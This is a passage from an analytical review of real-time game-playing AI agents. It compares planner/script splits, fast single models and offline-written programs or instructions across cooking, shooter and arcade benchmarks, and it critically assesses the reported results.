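Zhang and colleagues compared DPT-Agent with two common ways of organising a language-model agent. In *ReAct*, the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In *Reflexion*, it also criticises its own mistakes. Both baselines had the same code-as-policy output as DPT-Agent and also sent lists of conditional tasks to a script, so beating them does not directly show whether an agent needs a script.

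In the first experiment one cook worked alone, so the researchers switched off inference about a partner. Each score below is an average over 20 games, excluding the best five and the worst five.

| Planner model | ReAct: seconds per answer | ReAct: score | DPT-Agent: seconds per answer | DPT-Agent: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | 7.8 | −17 | 9.1 | 60 |
| QwQ-32b | 10.8 | 8 | 15.0 | 51 |
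| GPT-4o | 7.1 | 21 | 5.1 | 20.5 |
| Mistral-small-24b | 2.7 | 59.5 | 3.6 | −1.5 |

DPT-Agent scored higher than ReAct with 10 of 15 models. The gains were largest for models that reason at length, such as the first two in the table, while some quicker models did worse with DPT-Agent. DPT-Agent's cook was busy for at least 90% of the timesteps with every model. Reflexion's cook typically didn't move with three of the models.

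That last result suggests that the baselines shared DPT-Agent's output format but not its scripted default behaviour. The prompts also suggest this. Under the ReAct prompt, the model is supposed to supply enough tasks to keep the agent busy, while under the DPT-Agent prompt it is supposed to supply tasks only when the default behaviour needs correcting. If so, much of the gap in this experiment comes from what the cook does between the model's answers, which supports the scripted default more than any particular way of thinking.

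With a lone cook in a kitchen that the script's author knew well, the state machine with no language model scored 65, more than any agent that used one. GPT-4o, choosing macro actions directly at 0.9 seconds each, scored 46, and most other models that worked this way finished below zero. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DPT-Agent struggles to beat the state machine consistently. The result strongly supports scripted executors but somewhat weakens the case for adding a language-model planner.

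### With a partner

The planner has more to do when the agent has a partner, because the script's fixed priorities may duplicate the partner's work. In the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired the agent with three scripted partners: one that only prepared beef, one that only prepared lettuce, and one that only assembled and served. Averaged over 17 models and reasoning settings, DPT-Agent scored 47, Reflexion 15 and ReAct 12.

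The clearest case for letting a scripted executor act without waiting for the model comes from o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort, which took about 36 seconds, or 144 timesteps, per answer. As the planner in DPT-Agent it still scored 55 points, because a state machine kept acting between answers and the team missed only some good advice. Under ReAct, which has no state machine, it scored −43 and contributed nothing to any order.

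Inferring the partner's intentions made little difference here. Without this inference, DPT-Agent scored 44 on average, with standard errors of around 7 points. The inference raised the score in ten of the 17 settings and lowered it in seven.

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 71 university students and kept the data from 68, with 36 on one map and 32 on another. Each student played with four agents in random order, two games per agent. Each game lasted 500 timesteps, a little over two minutes. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini as the planner, and this time the researchers explicitly gave every baseline a state machine.

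| Agent | Score, first map (36 people) | Score, second map (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct with state machine | 99 | 115 |
| Reflexion with state machine | 98 | 120 |
| DPT-Agent without partner inference | 103 | 152 |
| DPT-Agent | 112 | 161 |

On the second map, DPT-Agent leads by 40 points or more, which is much larger than the standard errors of 8 to 11. On the first, it leads by 12 to 14 points with standard errors of 5 to 10, so chance may explain part of the lead. Zhang and colleagues regard the extra 8 or 9 points from partner inference as confirmation that it helps. That seems too strong, since the gap is about as large as the standard errors on both maps. The students ranked the full DPT-Agent as the best collaborator on the first map but preferred the version without partner inference on the second.

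Neither experiment with partners tested the state machine by itself. It might have matched DPT-Agent there as well, or it might have duplicated its partners' work by making burgers they were already making.

### PUBG Ally: the same split in a commercial shooter

PUBG: Battlegrounds is a *battle royale*, a shooter in which players land on a map, search it for weapons and fight until one player or team remains. Its maker, KRAFTON, announced in October 2025 that players would be able to test an AI teammate called PUBG Ally in early 2026. A public beta of about two weeks opened on 17 June 2026. The player and Ally form a team of two and talk by voice.

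Hyunseung Kim and Yujeong Son, who worked on Ally at KRAFTON, described the design in an interview with the chipmaker NVIDIA, which supplied much of the technology. A behaviour tree controls Ally's movement, aiming and responses to attacks at the game's tick rate. A language model above it, with 2 billion parameters (small by current standards), interprets what the player says, coordinates with them and decides how to reply.

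The model runs when the player speaks or something happens in the game. It looks up the facts it needs with separate tools for its own status, its teammate, nearby items and the fighting. Each tool returns a line or two of text from the game engine, such as Ally's weapon, ammunition and health. The model's words then go to a speech generator, and its chosen action goes to the behaviour tree. KRAFTON trained the model to look facts up again instead of relying on what it read earlier in the match, which is a sensible precaution against stale plans.

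All of this runs on the player's own computer. KRAFTON tried larger models on remote servers but found them too slow for live squad talk, because the network added to the model's delay. The local model shares the graphics card with the game, so the team compressed it to fit on cards with 8 GB of memory. They also kept part of the prompt the same between calls so that the computer could reuse its earlier work on that part.

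These descriptions come from the companies that make and promote the product, and they include few measurements. KRAFTON told NVIDIA that testers valued the small model's responsiveness, but did not give the delay between a player's request and Ally's reply. In its own announcement, NVIDIA says its small models for game characters can plan at "sub-second frequencies", but this describes the product line rather than Ally's speed in a match. Neither company gives a win rate or compares Ally with a version that has the behaviour tree but no language model.

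According to Inven Global's *'AI PUBG Teammate' Raised Through Tens of Thousands of Matches*, KRAFTON rented entire internet cafes and had more than 1,000 people play about 40,000 matches with development versions of its AI teammate. Kangwook Lee, its head of AI, said the team first judged versions with its own formula, a weighted sum of dialogue and action measures. The testers' rankings differed significantly from the formula's predictions, so the team kept adjusting the weights to match what players cared about. This suggests that a teammate that scores well on the measures designers find natural, such as speed or completed commands, may not be a good one.

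Lee also named a difficulty that the cooking studies barely touch, which is that Ally speaks while it acts, and its words and actions must not contradict each other. A behaviour tree that reacts within a tick can easily contradict what the model said a moment earlier. For instance, Ally may promise to follow the player just as the tree sends it behind a wall because somebody has opened fire. The faster the script reacts, the more often this can happen. HLA has a mild version of the problem. When no order is outstanding, it feeds Slow Mind's chat messages back to Fast Mind so that the next actions fit what the agent has just said.

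### What the script costs

Each executor here works in one small environment that someone described by hand. Liu and colleagues had to write code for seven types of macro action and a set of values for ranking them, and that work does not carry over even to another cooking game. Their commands make soup, while those Zhang and colleagues wrote make burgers and include "pass on", which puts a plate or an ingredient where the partner can reach it. HLA has no such command for an empty plate, so if a player asked for one in clear English, the Executor would have no command to run.

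KRAFTON reduced the work by limiting what Ally has to handle. Ally plays on one map, Sanhok, in one mode. A fixed list divides items into those it can use, those it can recognise but not use, and those it does not recognise at all. Kim and Son told NVIDIA that much of the engineering effort went into deciding which situations the behaviour tree should handle and which the model should handle. A developer who adopts this split for another game would have to make those decisions again.

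Adding more rules helps only for a while, because behaviour trees become cumbersome to maintain as they grow. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024) notes this problem in wargame agents. A missing rule also tends to go unnoticed. SwarmBrain's attack, for example, stalled at a walled-off entrance even though every component worked as designed. A language model above the script can't fix such a gap if it can only give commands from the script's vocabulary.

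Defenders of scripts can reply that writing them often takes only modest work. HIVE, the system in *Harnessing Language for Coordination* (2024), lets a player write a battle plan that a language model turns into orders for many units. Its designers wrote only five behaviour trees, which can serve many plans because the model fills in which types of unit each tree should target. This takes less work than writing a rule for every situation, though it still assumes that the designers chose the right five behaviours.

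Another reply is to have a language model write the script. *Agents Play Thousands of 3D Video Games* (2025) describes a compact notation for behaviour trees. Indentation shows the tree's structure, and each node either tries its branches in order or requires all of them to succeed. The notation is simple enough for a model to write and revise a tree from a description of a strategy, and the game can execute the tree directly. The agent still reacts quickly, and the programmer no longer writes each tree by hand.

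Someone still has to check whether the generated tree is any good. DPT-Agent's models write only a few conditions and actions at a time, not a complete tree, yet Zhang and colleagues found that many models, especially the smaller ones, made errors that the system could not check and that left it with invalid instructions. They doubted that the models of early 2025 could reliably write the state machine itself. Models have become much better at programming since then, so this part of the work has probably shrunk the most. Liu and colleagues suggest replacing the hand-written script with an executor trained by reinforcement learning to carry out the same macro actions. Training would replace the code for chopping a tomato, but a person would still have to decide that "chop a tomato" is one of the actions available to the planner.

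## The case for one fast model and no planner

If a single model picks every atomic action, the developer doesn't have to maintain a script or decide in advance which commands a planner may give, and no plan can go stale between one answer and the next. People who favour this approach treat latency as a property of the model. In Liu and colleagues' cooking game, the model was too slow to pick every move, and a script worked around this. A model that answered within one timestep would also have solved the problem.

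Some researchers compress an ordinary language model until it is quick enough. Others have the model choose from a list instead of writing text, or train a much smaller network on the game itself.

### Compressing a language model

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, start from the point that an action earns its reward in the world as it is when the action lands. If an agent observes the world at time *t* and takes Δ to respond, its total reward is

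*r* = Σ *R*(*a* | *E*(*t* + Δ))

where *a* is the action and *E*(*t* + Δ) is the environment after the delay. A mediocre answer that arrives in time can therefore earn more than an excellent one that arrives late. Kang and colleagues built two tests to find out how much quality is worth giving up for speed.

The trading test replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from one day in August 2024. Each agent starts with $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the model decides whether to trade. A simulated exchange then gives faster models better prices, and this advantage shrinks linearly as response time increases.

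In the other test, language models control the characters in the fighting game Street Fighter. Each model receives a short text with its character's moves and its own recent actions. Kang and colleagues ran 40 matches between each pair of models and turned the results into a rating.

The models came from one family, Qwen2.5, and ranged from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Smaller models respond faster, and so do models that store their numbers less precisely. Cutting the usual 16 bits per number to 8 can double the speed with almost no loss of quality. Cutting to 4 bits can quadruple it but often ruins the answers. Kang and colleagues' method, FPX, mixes the two:

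1. It runs the model at 16 bits on sample text and records the output of each layer.
2. It reruns each layer at 4 bits on the same input and measures the relative error, *ε* = ‖*A*₁₆ − *A*₄‖ / ‖*A*₁₆‖, where *A* is the layer's output.
3. It assigns 4 bits to the fraction *γ* of layers with the smallest errors, and 8 bits to the rest.
4. The researchers try several values of *γ* with each model size and keep the one that does best in the test.

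With *γ* = 0.3, the average precision is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8 bits.

| Test | Parameters | Average bits | Latency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | +17.2% in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| Trading | 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | +26.5% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | rating −0.44 |
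| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 8 | 222 ms | rating 2.19 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | rating 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | rating −1.25 |

The small models did well in Street Fighter partly because the game needs little strategy. A small model can pick a sensible punch or block, especially as Kang and colleagues gave the smaller ones example moves for each character. Each action takes about 200 ms to play out, so a character can make about five a second, and the 3-billion-parameter model, at 195 ms, just keeps up. The 1.5-billion-parameter model made worse choices, and its extra speed didn't help because characters could not act any faster. Poor judgement did much more harm in trading, where the 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every precision because it often failed to recognise a profitable opportunity.

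Kang and colleagues overstate what mixed precision added when they describe gains of up to 80% in win rate and up to 26.52% in daily yield. The 26.52% is the yield itself, and ordinary 8-bit precision already reached 23.14%. The 80% is the share of matches that the compressed 3-billion-parameter model won against its own 16-bit version, or 32 of 40. The 8-bit version won 29 of 40, so the difference could easily be luck, and the researchers report only the best setting for each model. The harm from compressing too far is much clearer, since the same model won 5 of 40 matches with 60% of its layers at 4 bits.

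Every agent in these tests chooses its own actions, so the results show how to tune a single fast model, but not whether it would beat a slower model with a script to carry out its plans.

### Choosing from a list

Compression makes each token cheaper, but every token still needs its own pass through the network. A decision model, as *JevVibe* (2026) explains, evaluates all the listed answers in parallel. It reads the situation, the question and the options, gives each option *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and turns the scores into probabilities:

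*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose Mario is approaching a gap and the options are "run", "jump" and "wait". If their scores are 2, 3 and 0.5, the probabilities are 25%, 69% and 6%, and Mario jumps. A longer list of options gives the model more text to read but no extra tokens to generate.

An ordinary language model needs little alteration to work this way. It already scores every possible next token, so *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) labels the options A, B, C and so on, keeps only the scores for those letters, and trains the model on example decisions. The open Decision 3.0 models, described in *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), instead compare their internal representation of the question with that of each option.

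The best-known decision model is Jev, from the start-up TypeSafe AI. Its founder, Almeida (2026), writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev gives up text generation to be two orders of magnitude faster and more efficient than existing language models. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that Jev answers yes/no questions, picks from a set of options, or places something on a scale, and that one request can carry many questions. OpenAI's Decisions API also accepts images, according to *DICE* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft has released a model for sorting requests, checking work and controlling workflows. The makers of these products sell them mainly to automate software, and games are a sideline.

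The time this saves depends on the comparison. *Learning to Formalize* (2026) cites a test in which Jev had a median latency of 138 ms, while the language model Qwen3.6-27B took 8.4 seconds to write its answer. Qwen took about one second when the testers read off the likelihood of each option instead. Most of the saving therefore comes from skipping the writing, which an open model can also do. The remaining gap reflects a mix of differences in the model, the hardware and the servers. TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 ms, but *Typed Decision Models* (2026) points out that the company has not published Jev's architecture or its results on public benchmarks.

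In exchange for speed, the developer has to list the possible moves, and a decision model cannot propose one that is not on the list. Jev accepts at most 255 options per question. That is enough for Snake, but an order in SwarmBrain names a type of unit, an action and one of 16 mineral fields. Five types of unit and four actions would already make 5 × 4 × 16 = 320 combinations. The developer could ask for the unit, the action and the target in separate questions, but Jev answers questions in parallel, so the chosen target might not suit the chosen action.

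Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate", which is true only in the sense that its answer always comes from the list. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) describes how decision models can give an option's name more weight than its definition. If a game developer defined an option called "hold" as "keep firing", a model might choose it to make the character stand still. The output would be valid, but the character would keep firing and waste ammunition.

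### A Doom player with 1.3 million parameters

A model built for only one game can be far smaller. Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026), in *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, trained a network about 92,000 times smaller than the largest language model they compared it with. It turns each frame of the shooter Doom into a 40-by-25 grid of characters, with denser characters for brighter spots, plus a map of how far away each spot is. It scores four actions: shoot, move forward, turn left and turn right. A simple rule can combine them, so the player can turn and shoot at once.

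One of the researchers played Doom for about two hours to produce 31,645 frames of training data. The network predicted the human's action in 57.7% of the frames it had not seen, compared with 25% for random guessing. It takes 31 ms per decision on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Doom runs at 35 frames a second and the agent decides once every four frames, so it has 114 ms for each decision.

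In the test, enemies approach from all sides of a circular arena for up to 60 seconds. The language models received the same grid and distance map as text. Golchinfar and colleagues also ran a "fair mode", in which each decision covers 20 frames (571 ms), to reduce the penalty for slow answers. The table below gives survival time in game seconds and kills ("frags") per episode.

| Agent | Time per decision | Survival | Frags | Survival in fair mode | Frags in fair mode |
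|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, 1.3M parameters | 31 ms | 44 s | 17.8 | 19 s | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 646 ms | 12 s | 0 | 17 s | 0 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 920 ms | 9 s | 0.8 | 9 s | 0.5 |
| Nemotron-120B | 8.9 s | 10 s | 0.6 | 8 s | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13.3 s | 10 s | 0.7 | 9 s | 0.3 |

At normal speed, the tiny network scored 178 frags in ten episodes, and the four language models scored 13 between them. Fair mode narrowed the gap mainly by making the network play worse. The network lost more than half its survival time and nearly all its frags, while only one language model, GPT-4o-mini, survived noticeably longer than before. Much of the network's skill evidently came from correcting its aim nine times a second. It had also learned from play recorded at that rate, which may be another reason slower decisions hurt it.

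The language models had other handicaps. Their prompt explained the controls but included no instruction to kill anything, so GPT-4o-mini mostly spun on the spot. They had no memory of earlier frames. All four can read images, but they were given a picture made of punctuation instead. Language models often group several punctuation marks into one token, which destroys the picture's layout. Golchinfar and colleagues discuss most of these problems, but they also blame latency. They paced the game with pauses between frames and do not say clearly whether it kept running while a model composed its answer. If it waited, the slow models lost because they played badly, not because they were slow. The result is better evidence for training a specialist on a narrow task than for any particular estimate of how much delay hurts performance.

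### Larger policies and the return of the clock

Gamer, built by Run Luo and others, is a more ambitious policy with 8 billion parameters that plays through the keyboard and mouse. Meng Luo and colleagues report its results in their survey of AI for games. On four public game benchmarks, letting the game run while the model thought cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score by 34.5 points, to 17.6. Gamer lost only 4.4 points and finished at 29.5. With the game paused, GPT-5.6 Sol had therefore led by about 52 to 34.

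The same reversal appears in Grand Theft Auto V. *ZETA* (2026) compares a trained policy with GPT-6.2-sol on 47 stretches of the game's main story. With the game running, the trained policy succeeded 66% of the time and GPT-6.2-sol, which controlled the gamepad directly, succeeded 36% of the time. GPT-6.2-sol succeeded 74% of the time when the game paused while it reasoned, so delay roughly halved its success rate.

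Advocates of a single fast model can fairly cite both results, since a weaker model beat a stronger one by responding in time. A fast policy can still need a lot of hardware. The GTA policy used eight data-centre graphics processors per game, while KRAFTON's PUBG teammate had only a single card available.

### Speed without foresight

The paused results also count against relying on one fast model, because the larger models made better decisions when given time. A faster model doesn't gain that judgement by answering more often, since many quick choices about where to send one soldier don't replace a decision about which army to build. In Tang and colleagues' test, Jev answered in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of tasks, while the much slower GPT-6 Astra did so on 36%. Jev did outscore GPT-6.1-sol in Pan and colleagues' live games, by 13.51 points to 1.51, but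 both scores were low on a scale that runs to 100.

A defender can answer that a network can learn foresight in training instead of deliberating during play. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which Luo and colleagues cite as landmarks of large-scale training, played complex real-time strategy games using trained networks without a language-model planner. Training teaches such networks which early moves help later. A network can also learn to allow for its own delay. The 2-billion-parameter agent in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) trained with a simulated delay of 3 seconds, or 15 ticks, and had access to the actions it had already queued. It therefore had to choose each action for the situation that would exist when the action took effect, which is the situation that matters in Kang and colleagues' formula.

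This reply moves the cost into training. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five each learned one game. The Doom network knows one arena and would need new training data for another level. Chen, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *CombatVLA*, trained a model only for fighting in 3D action role-playing games. Broader policies need a great deal of recorded play:

- Gamer learned from about 2,400 hours of gameplay, followed by about 1,000 hours of annotated play in Honkai: Star Rail and a stage of reinforcement learning.
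- *An Open Model for Real-Time Video Game Playing* (2026) uses more than 8,300 hours of human play.
- NitroGen, from Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, uses 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games.

More data also addresses *causal confusion*, a fault in which a network copies a pattern without its cause. *An Open Model for Real-Time Video Game Playing* gives the example of a driving policy that brakes because it sees brake lights. Such a policy can match the recordings closely and still fail when it drives.

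Some of this learning carries over to other games. In *Lumine* (2025), a policy completed 100-minute missions in Wuthering Waves and the five-hour first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail without further training on either. Both are 3D adventure games much like the one it learned from. In a controlled study that Luo and colleagues summarise, more varied training data improved performance in related game worlds but did little for distant ones. Gamer's success rates rose from 34% to 80% and from 48% to 84% on two quests left out of its training, but both quests were in a game it had trained on. Not every broad policy can follow instructions, either. NitroGen learned to act on what it sees without language instructions, so a teammate built on it could not chop three tomatoes on request.

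Faster inference is the strongest argument for waiting instead of building a split agent. In 2023, hosted models often took seconds or more to respond. By 2026, developers could also use Jev, and models from OpenAI and Google tuned for live interaction. A developer who writes a large script to hide a slow model may find the delay gone before the script is finished. This is a good reason not to build a complex system for a game that needs only a few moves a second.

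The case for a single fast model is less persuasive at higher speeds. In a game at 60 frames a second, such as Pan and colleagues' river shooter, an answer that takes 138 ms arrives nine frames after the observation, and even the Doom network's 31 ms would take two frames. Running a model on a remote server also adds network delay. Developers have used much of the extra speed for longer reasoning. GPT-6.1-sol took longer to give one answer in Snake than SwarmBrain's GPT-3.5-turbo took to give a full round of StarCraft orders in 2024. Faster chips would shorten a planner's delay too, and a decision model can work underneath a planner, as when researchers paired Jev with GPT-6 in StarCraft II.

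## The case for planning before play and running only code or fixed instructions

A decision model that works under a planner still relies on planner calls while the game runs. Some researchers would drop those calls. They let a strong model think before or between games and save the result as a program or a set of instructions. During play, only the program or a fast model following the instructions runs. The strong model can spend an hour on a decision because no game is in progress.

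In the cooking games with a single cook, the state machine alone scored higher than any agent that used a language model, which favours this view. But people wrote that state machine, and in much of the recent work a language model writes the program instead.

### Writing a program by trial and error

Zheng, Ren and He (2026), in *Program Distillation*, gave language models 27 control tasks from Gym, including Pong, Blackjack, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated humanoid walk. Each task starts with a simple program that runs but usually plays badly. The model then edits it repeatedly, roughly as follows:

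```
best       = starting_program
best_score = play(best, PRACTICE_GAMES)
for attempt in range(30):
    candidate = model.edit(best, results_so_far)
    score     = play(candidate, PRACTICE_GAMES)
    if valid(candidate) and score > best_score:
        best, best_score = candidate, score
final_score = play(best, NEW_GAMES)
```

The practice games and the final test use different random seeds, the numbers that determine how each game unfolds, so memorising the practice games does not help. A supervising script prompts the model when progress stalls and reopens the session if the model ends it early. The finished program cannot load trained weights or use the network, so it makes no model calls.

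Zheng and colleagues call the process distillation, by analogy with training a small neural network to copy a large one. Here the language model is the teacher and the program is the student. In the 244 runs that improved on the starting program, the first improvement supplied 69% of the total gain on average. Changes to a program's structure succeeded about as often as changes to its numbers (33% against 35% of attempts), but a typical successful structural change contributed six times as much gain.

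### When a weaker but faster student wins

Write *C* for the score a player would get if the game waited for it, Λ for the score it loses to delay, and *J* for the score it actually gets. For a teacher *T* and a student *S*,

*J*(*T*) − *J*(*S*) = [*C*(*T*) − *C*(*S*)] − [Λ(*T*) − Λ(*S*)]

so the student wins when

Λ(*T*) − Λ(*S*) > *C*(*T*) − *C*(*S*)

Suppose the teacher would score 80 in a paused game and the student 50. If delay lowers the teacher's score by 60 points and the student's by 5, the teacher finishes with 20 and the student with 45. The student loses 55 fewer points to delay, which outweighs its 30-point disadvantage in skill.

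Λ is defined as whatever the delay takes away, so the equation holds for any two players and cannot predict which of them will win. That makes it closer to an accounting identity than to a theoretical argument that speed and quality need not conflict, which is how Zheng and colleagues present it. Finding out which player wins requires measuring scores both with the game waiting and with it running.

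### Scores that leave out delay

Zheng and colleagues measured only the first kind. They scaled the scores so that 0 and 1 correspond to fixed reference results for each task, and the table shows averages over all 27 tasks. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and SemIf-4B is an open decision model similar to Jev.

| Player | Score | Hours to build | Time to run the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
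| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.728 | 23.0 | 96 seconds |
| Programs by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.686 | 13.4 | 88 seconds |
| PPO | 0.656 | 5.1 | 147 seconds |
| Programs by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.443 | 11.8 | 62 seconds |
| SemIf-4B | 0.239 | none | 73.6 hours |
| Starting programs | 0.204 | none | not reported |

None of these scores penalize delay, because Gym waits for every action. In a side experiment, Zheng and colleagues had the language model GLM-5.3 choose every move itself in CartPole, where a cart slides left or right to keep a pole upright. It got the maximum score but took 9.4 hours, or more than a minute per move. CartPole simulates 50 moves a second, so in real time the pole would have fallen long before the model chose its first move.

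The table therefore compares *C*, and the student's advantage in the inequality depends on Λ. SemIf-4B scored badly because it made poor choices, not because it was slow. On a live clock it would probably do even worse, while the programs and the PPO networks would lose little.

About three-quarters of the Opus programs' lead over PPO comes from the 11 tasks with a short list of possible actions. On the 16 tasks that need continuous control, such as setting how hard to turn each joint, the programs scored 0.633 and PPO scored 0.603. PPO had one training run per task, of at most a million steps, which is little training for a humanoid. Only five of the ten models that Zheng and colleagues tried wrote programs that beat PPO on average, and Jev was not among the decision models.

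Running GLM-5.3 five times in parallel and keeping the best program for each task raised its score from 0.718 to 0.746, but took 400 hours instead of 38.

Access to the rules can shorten the search for a good program. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World*, let a coding agent read the environment's source code before it wrote a program. They report programs that match or beat reinforcement learning after much less practice, and in some tasks after none. But few commercial games come with their source code, and physical settings such as kitchens have none.

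### Programs on a live clock

*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* tests the idea more fairly, on 170 tasks in 34 games that run without pausing. Qwen3.8-27B, a mid-sized model, studies a recording of up to a minute of play and writes a program that reads the screen and can choose an action five times a second. It then revises the program over up to eight one-minute attempts. In one surfing game with a target of 800 points, the recorded play reached 485, the first program 751 and the revised program 893.

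On average the programs got 47.80% of the way to the goal, compared with 30.90% for the 2-billion-parameter model from the same study, which plays directly. But the programs were scored on the best of up to eight attempts, while the small model was scored on one three-minute game. If the small model is also scored on its best of four games on each task, its average rises to 44.57%, which closes most of the gap, though it then has more playing time than the programs had.

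On 31 of the tasks, the researchers also compared Qwen3.8-27B's direct play with the programs it wrote. It got 26.46% of the way when it played directly and 32.30% through the programs. The programs did better on 20 tasks and worse on 8, but this is only mild evidence for them because the 95% interval for the difference, −1.6 to 13.2 points, includes zero.

The type of game mattered more. In puzzles, the programs reached 71%, compared with 36% for the small model. In platform games, where a character runs and jumps between ledges, they reached 29%, compared with 23%. A program for the sliding-tile puzzle 2048 can read the board exactly and pick a move in about 5 milliseconds, whereas a program for a platform game has to interpret a cluttered, moving picture.

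### Written advice for a fast model

The offline thinking doesn't have to end in a program. In the method that Pan and colleagues call TORSI (Two-Timescale Offline Recursive Self-Improvement), GPT-6.1-sol is a slow teacher that writes instructions for Jev, the fast student. Each of their six game types has 30 tasks, which they divide into ten for feedback, ten for validation and ten for the final test. One round of teaching goes like this:

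1. Jev plays the feedback tasks on a live clock, and the system records what it saw, what it chose, how old each action was and what happened.
2. GPT-6.1-sol studies the failures. It goes back to saved moments, with the game paused or slowed, and tries other actions.
3. It drafts instructions. Jev tries them on feedback tasks at live speed, and the teacher revises them.
4. Jev plays the validation tasks with the finished draft. The draft replaces the old instructions for that game only if the average score is strictly higher.

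The instructions are short rules based on what Jev can observe. In Mario, one rule is to release the jump button before starting another jump. In Snake, one is to keep an escape route instead of chasing food into a dead end. The teacher does nothing during scored play.

Two rounds raised Jev's average test score from 13.51 to 24.19 out of 100, with gains in all six games, for about $24 in model fees. Even with the instructions, Jev was still far from playing well and scored below the teacher, which averaged about 44 when the games paused for it.

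The practice turned out to matter more than the teacher's reading of the failures. Pan and colleagues removed the two kinds of practice from the first round:

| First-round instructions | Average test score |
|---|---|
| None (Jev's original instructions) | 13.51 |
| From recorded failures only | 13.08 |
| Failures and teacher practice | 14.14 |
| Failures and student practice | 13.07 |
| Failures and both kinds of practice | 19.35 |

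Advice from a strong model that only read the recordings didn't help. To be useful, the model had to find an action that worked and then check that Jev could carry it out in time. Pan and colleagues did not match the budgets, so the version with both kinds of practice may also have had more practice in total.

New instructions sometimes lowered scores. In the second round, Jev's validation score fell from 32 to 22 in Mario and from 47 to 26 in Temple, an obstacle-running game, so both games kept their first-round instructions. The validation step is meant to catch such drops, but scores on ten tasks are noisy. In the version without practice, a Temple draft passed validation when the score rose from 3.7 to 4.5, but the test score then fell from 10.9 to 4.2.

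Pan and colleagues also gave Jev's finished instructions to other models. The average score of StartLux 4B, a small decision model, rose from 12.22 to 25.05, although about four-fifths of that gain came from Temple. The larger StartLux 27B improved overall but fell from 33 to 24 in Tetris and from 37 to 35 in Temple, the two games in which it had already scored far above Jev. Rules that corrected Jev's mistakes may have hindered the larger model in those games because it wasn't making the same mistakes.

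### Skills that resist being written as rules

Some skills are hard to write down as either a program or a page of advice. GameSense, the system in *Cultivating Game Sense for Yourself* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2025), uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, to build separate modules for the fast parts of a game. The model still plans exploration, but the modules handle fighting and shooting without waiting for it.

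GameSense's modules beat Cradle, an agent whose model chooses the actions itself and pauses the game when it can. In Black Myth: Wukong, which does not allow an immediate pause during combat, GameSense won 95% of fights with ordinary enemies and Cradle won 25%. In Doom, the figures were 85% and 10%.

For ordinary enemies, the model wrote rules and improved them based on the results. Its Doom module, for example, first had an object detector look for "people" and "hand", and the model later added "head" and "torso". Rules alone won 15% of 20 boss fights according to the paper's results table, or 10% according to its text, while a small neural network that learned each fight by reinforcement learning won 60%. The model still helped offline by writing the reward that guided the training. When the character dodged constantly and seldom attacked, the model cut the reward for dodging.

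So the boss fights are stronger evidence against hand-written rules than against preparing in advance, since a trained network also acts without a planner. Training one requires a game that can restart the same fight many times, and Lu and colleagues used cheats to teleport the character back after each death.

An opponent who adapts is another difficulty. *AutoHarness* (2026) describes complete programs for 16 one-player text games. These programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas testing GPT-5.2 on the same games cost about $640. The paper leaves out two-player games because a good move there depends on what the opponent will do, and a program would often have to search through possible replies during play.

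Even when code can express the right behaviour, the model may not write that code. *HuGo* (2026) has a language model write and revise control programs for a humanoid robot, and the revisions raised success rates by up to 40 percentage points. In one task, the model detected that the robot was pushing a box off its support but did not identify the arm's approach as the cause. No revision fixed the approach, although a small change to the program could have.

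### Meeting something nobody practised

The more serious objection is that code or fixed instructions may fail when something happens that never came up during practice. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* points out that a program follows a mistaken assumption as reliably as a correct one. Neither Program Distillation nor TORSI tests this objection, because their final tests use new levels and seeds of games that the system has already practised. Good scores on those tests show that the programs and instructions can handle ordinary variation, but not whether they can handle a new rule or a new kind of enemy.

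The NetHack study by Cupiał and colleagues comes closer, since no library of skills covers everything in that game. The skills cut the average cost of a game by 86%, from $4.35 to $0.59. GPT-5 accounts for most of the money saved, but the saving is still over 80% without it. In seven smaller test levels, the skills also raised GPT-5's success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. But people wrote the skills, and the language model still chose among them during play, so the study is good evidence for handing routine decisions to code but not for removing the planner.

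After each basic command, their software checks whether the character has lost health or a new enemy has come within reach. If so, it stops the current skill and returns control to the planner, which can choose to fight or flee. Without a planner, control can pass only to another rule that somebody wrote in advance.

A planner also depends on the skills available to it. When Cupiał and colleagues removed the exploration and staircase skills, an agent that could act only through skills could hardly descend through the dungeon, whatever the model planned.

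SwarmBrain's attack stalled at a walled-off entrance. A program with a rule for walls would respond within a tick, but one without that rule would keep failing until the match ended. A planner that takes 4 seconds per answer would need 4 to 8 seconds to send the army elsewhere, provided that its summary of the map included the wall. That delay could lose a one-minute game, but in a twenty-minute match it would do much less harm than having no response to the wall.

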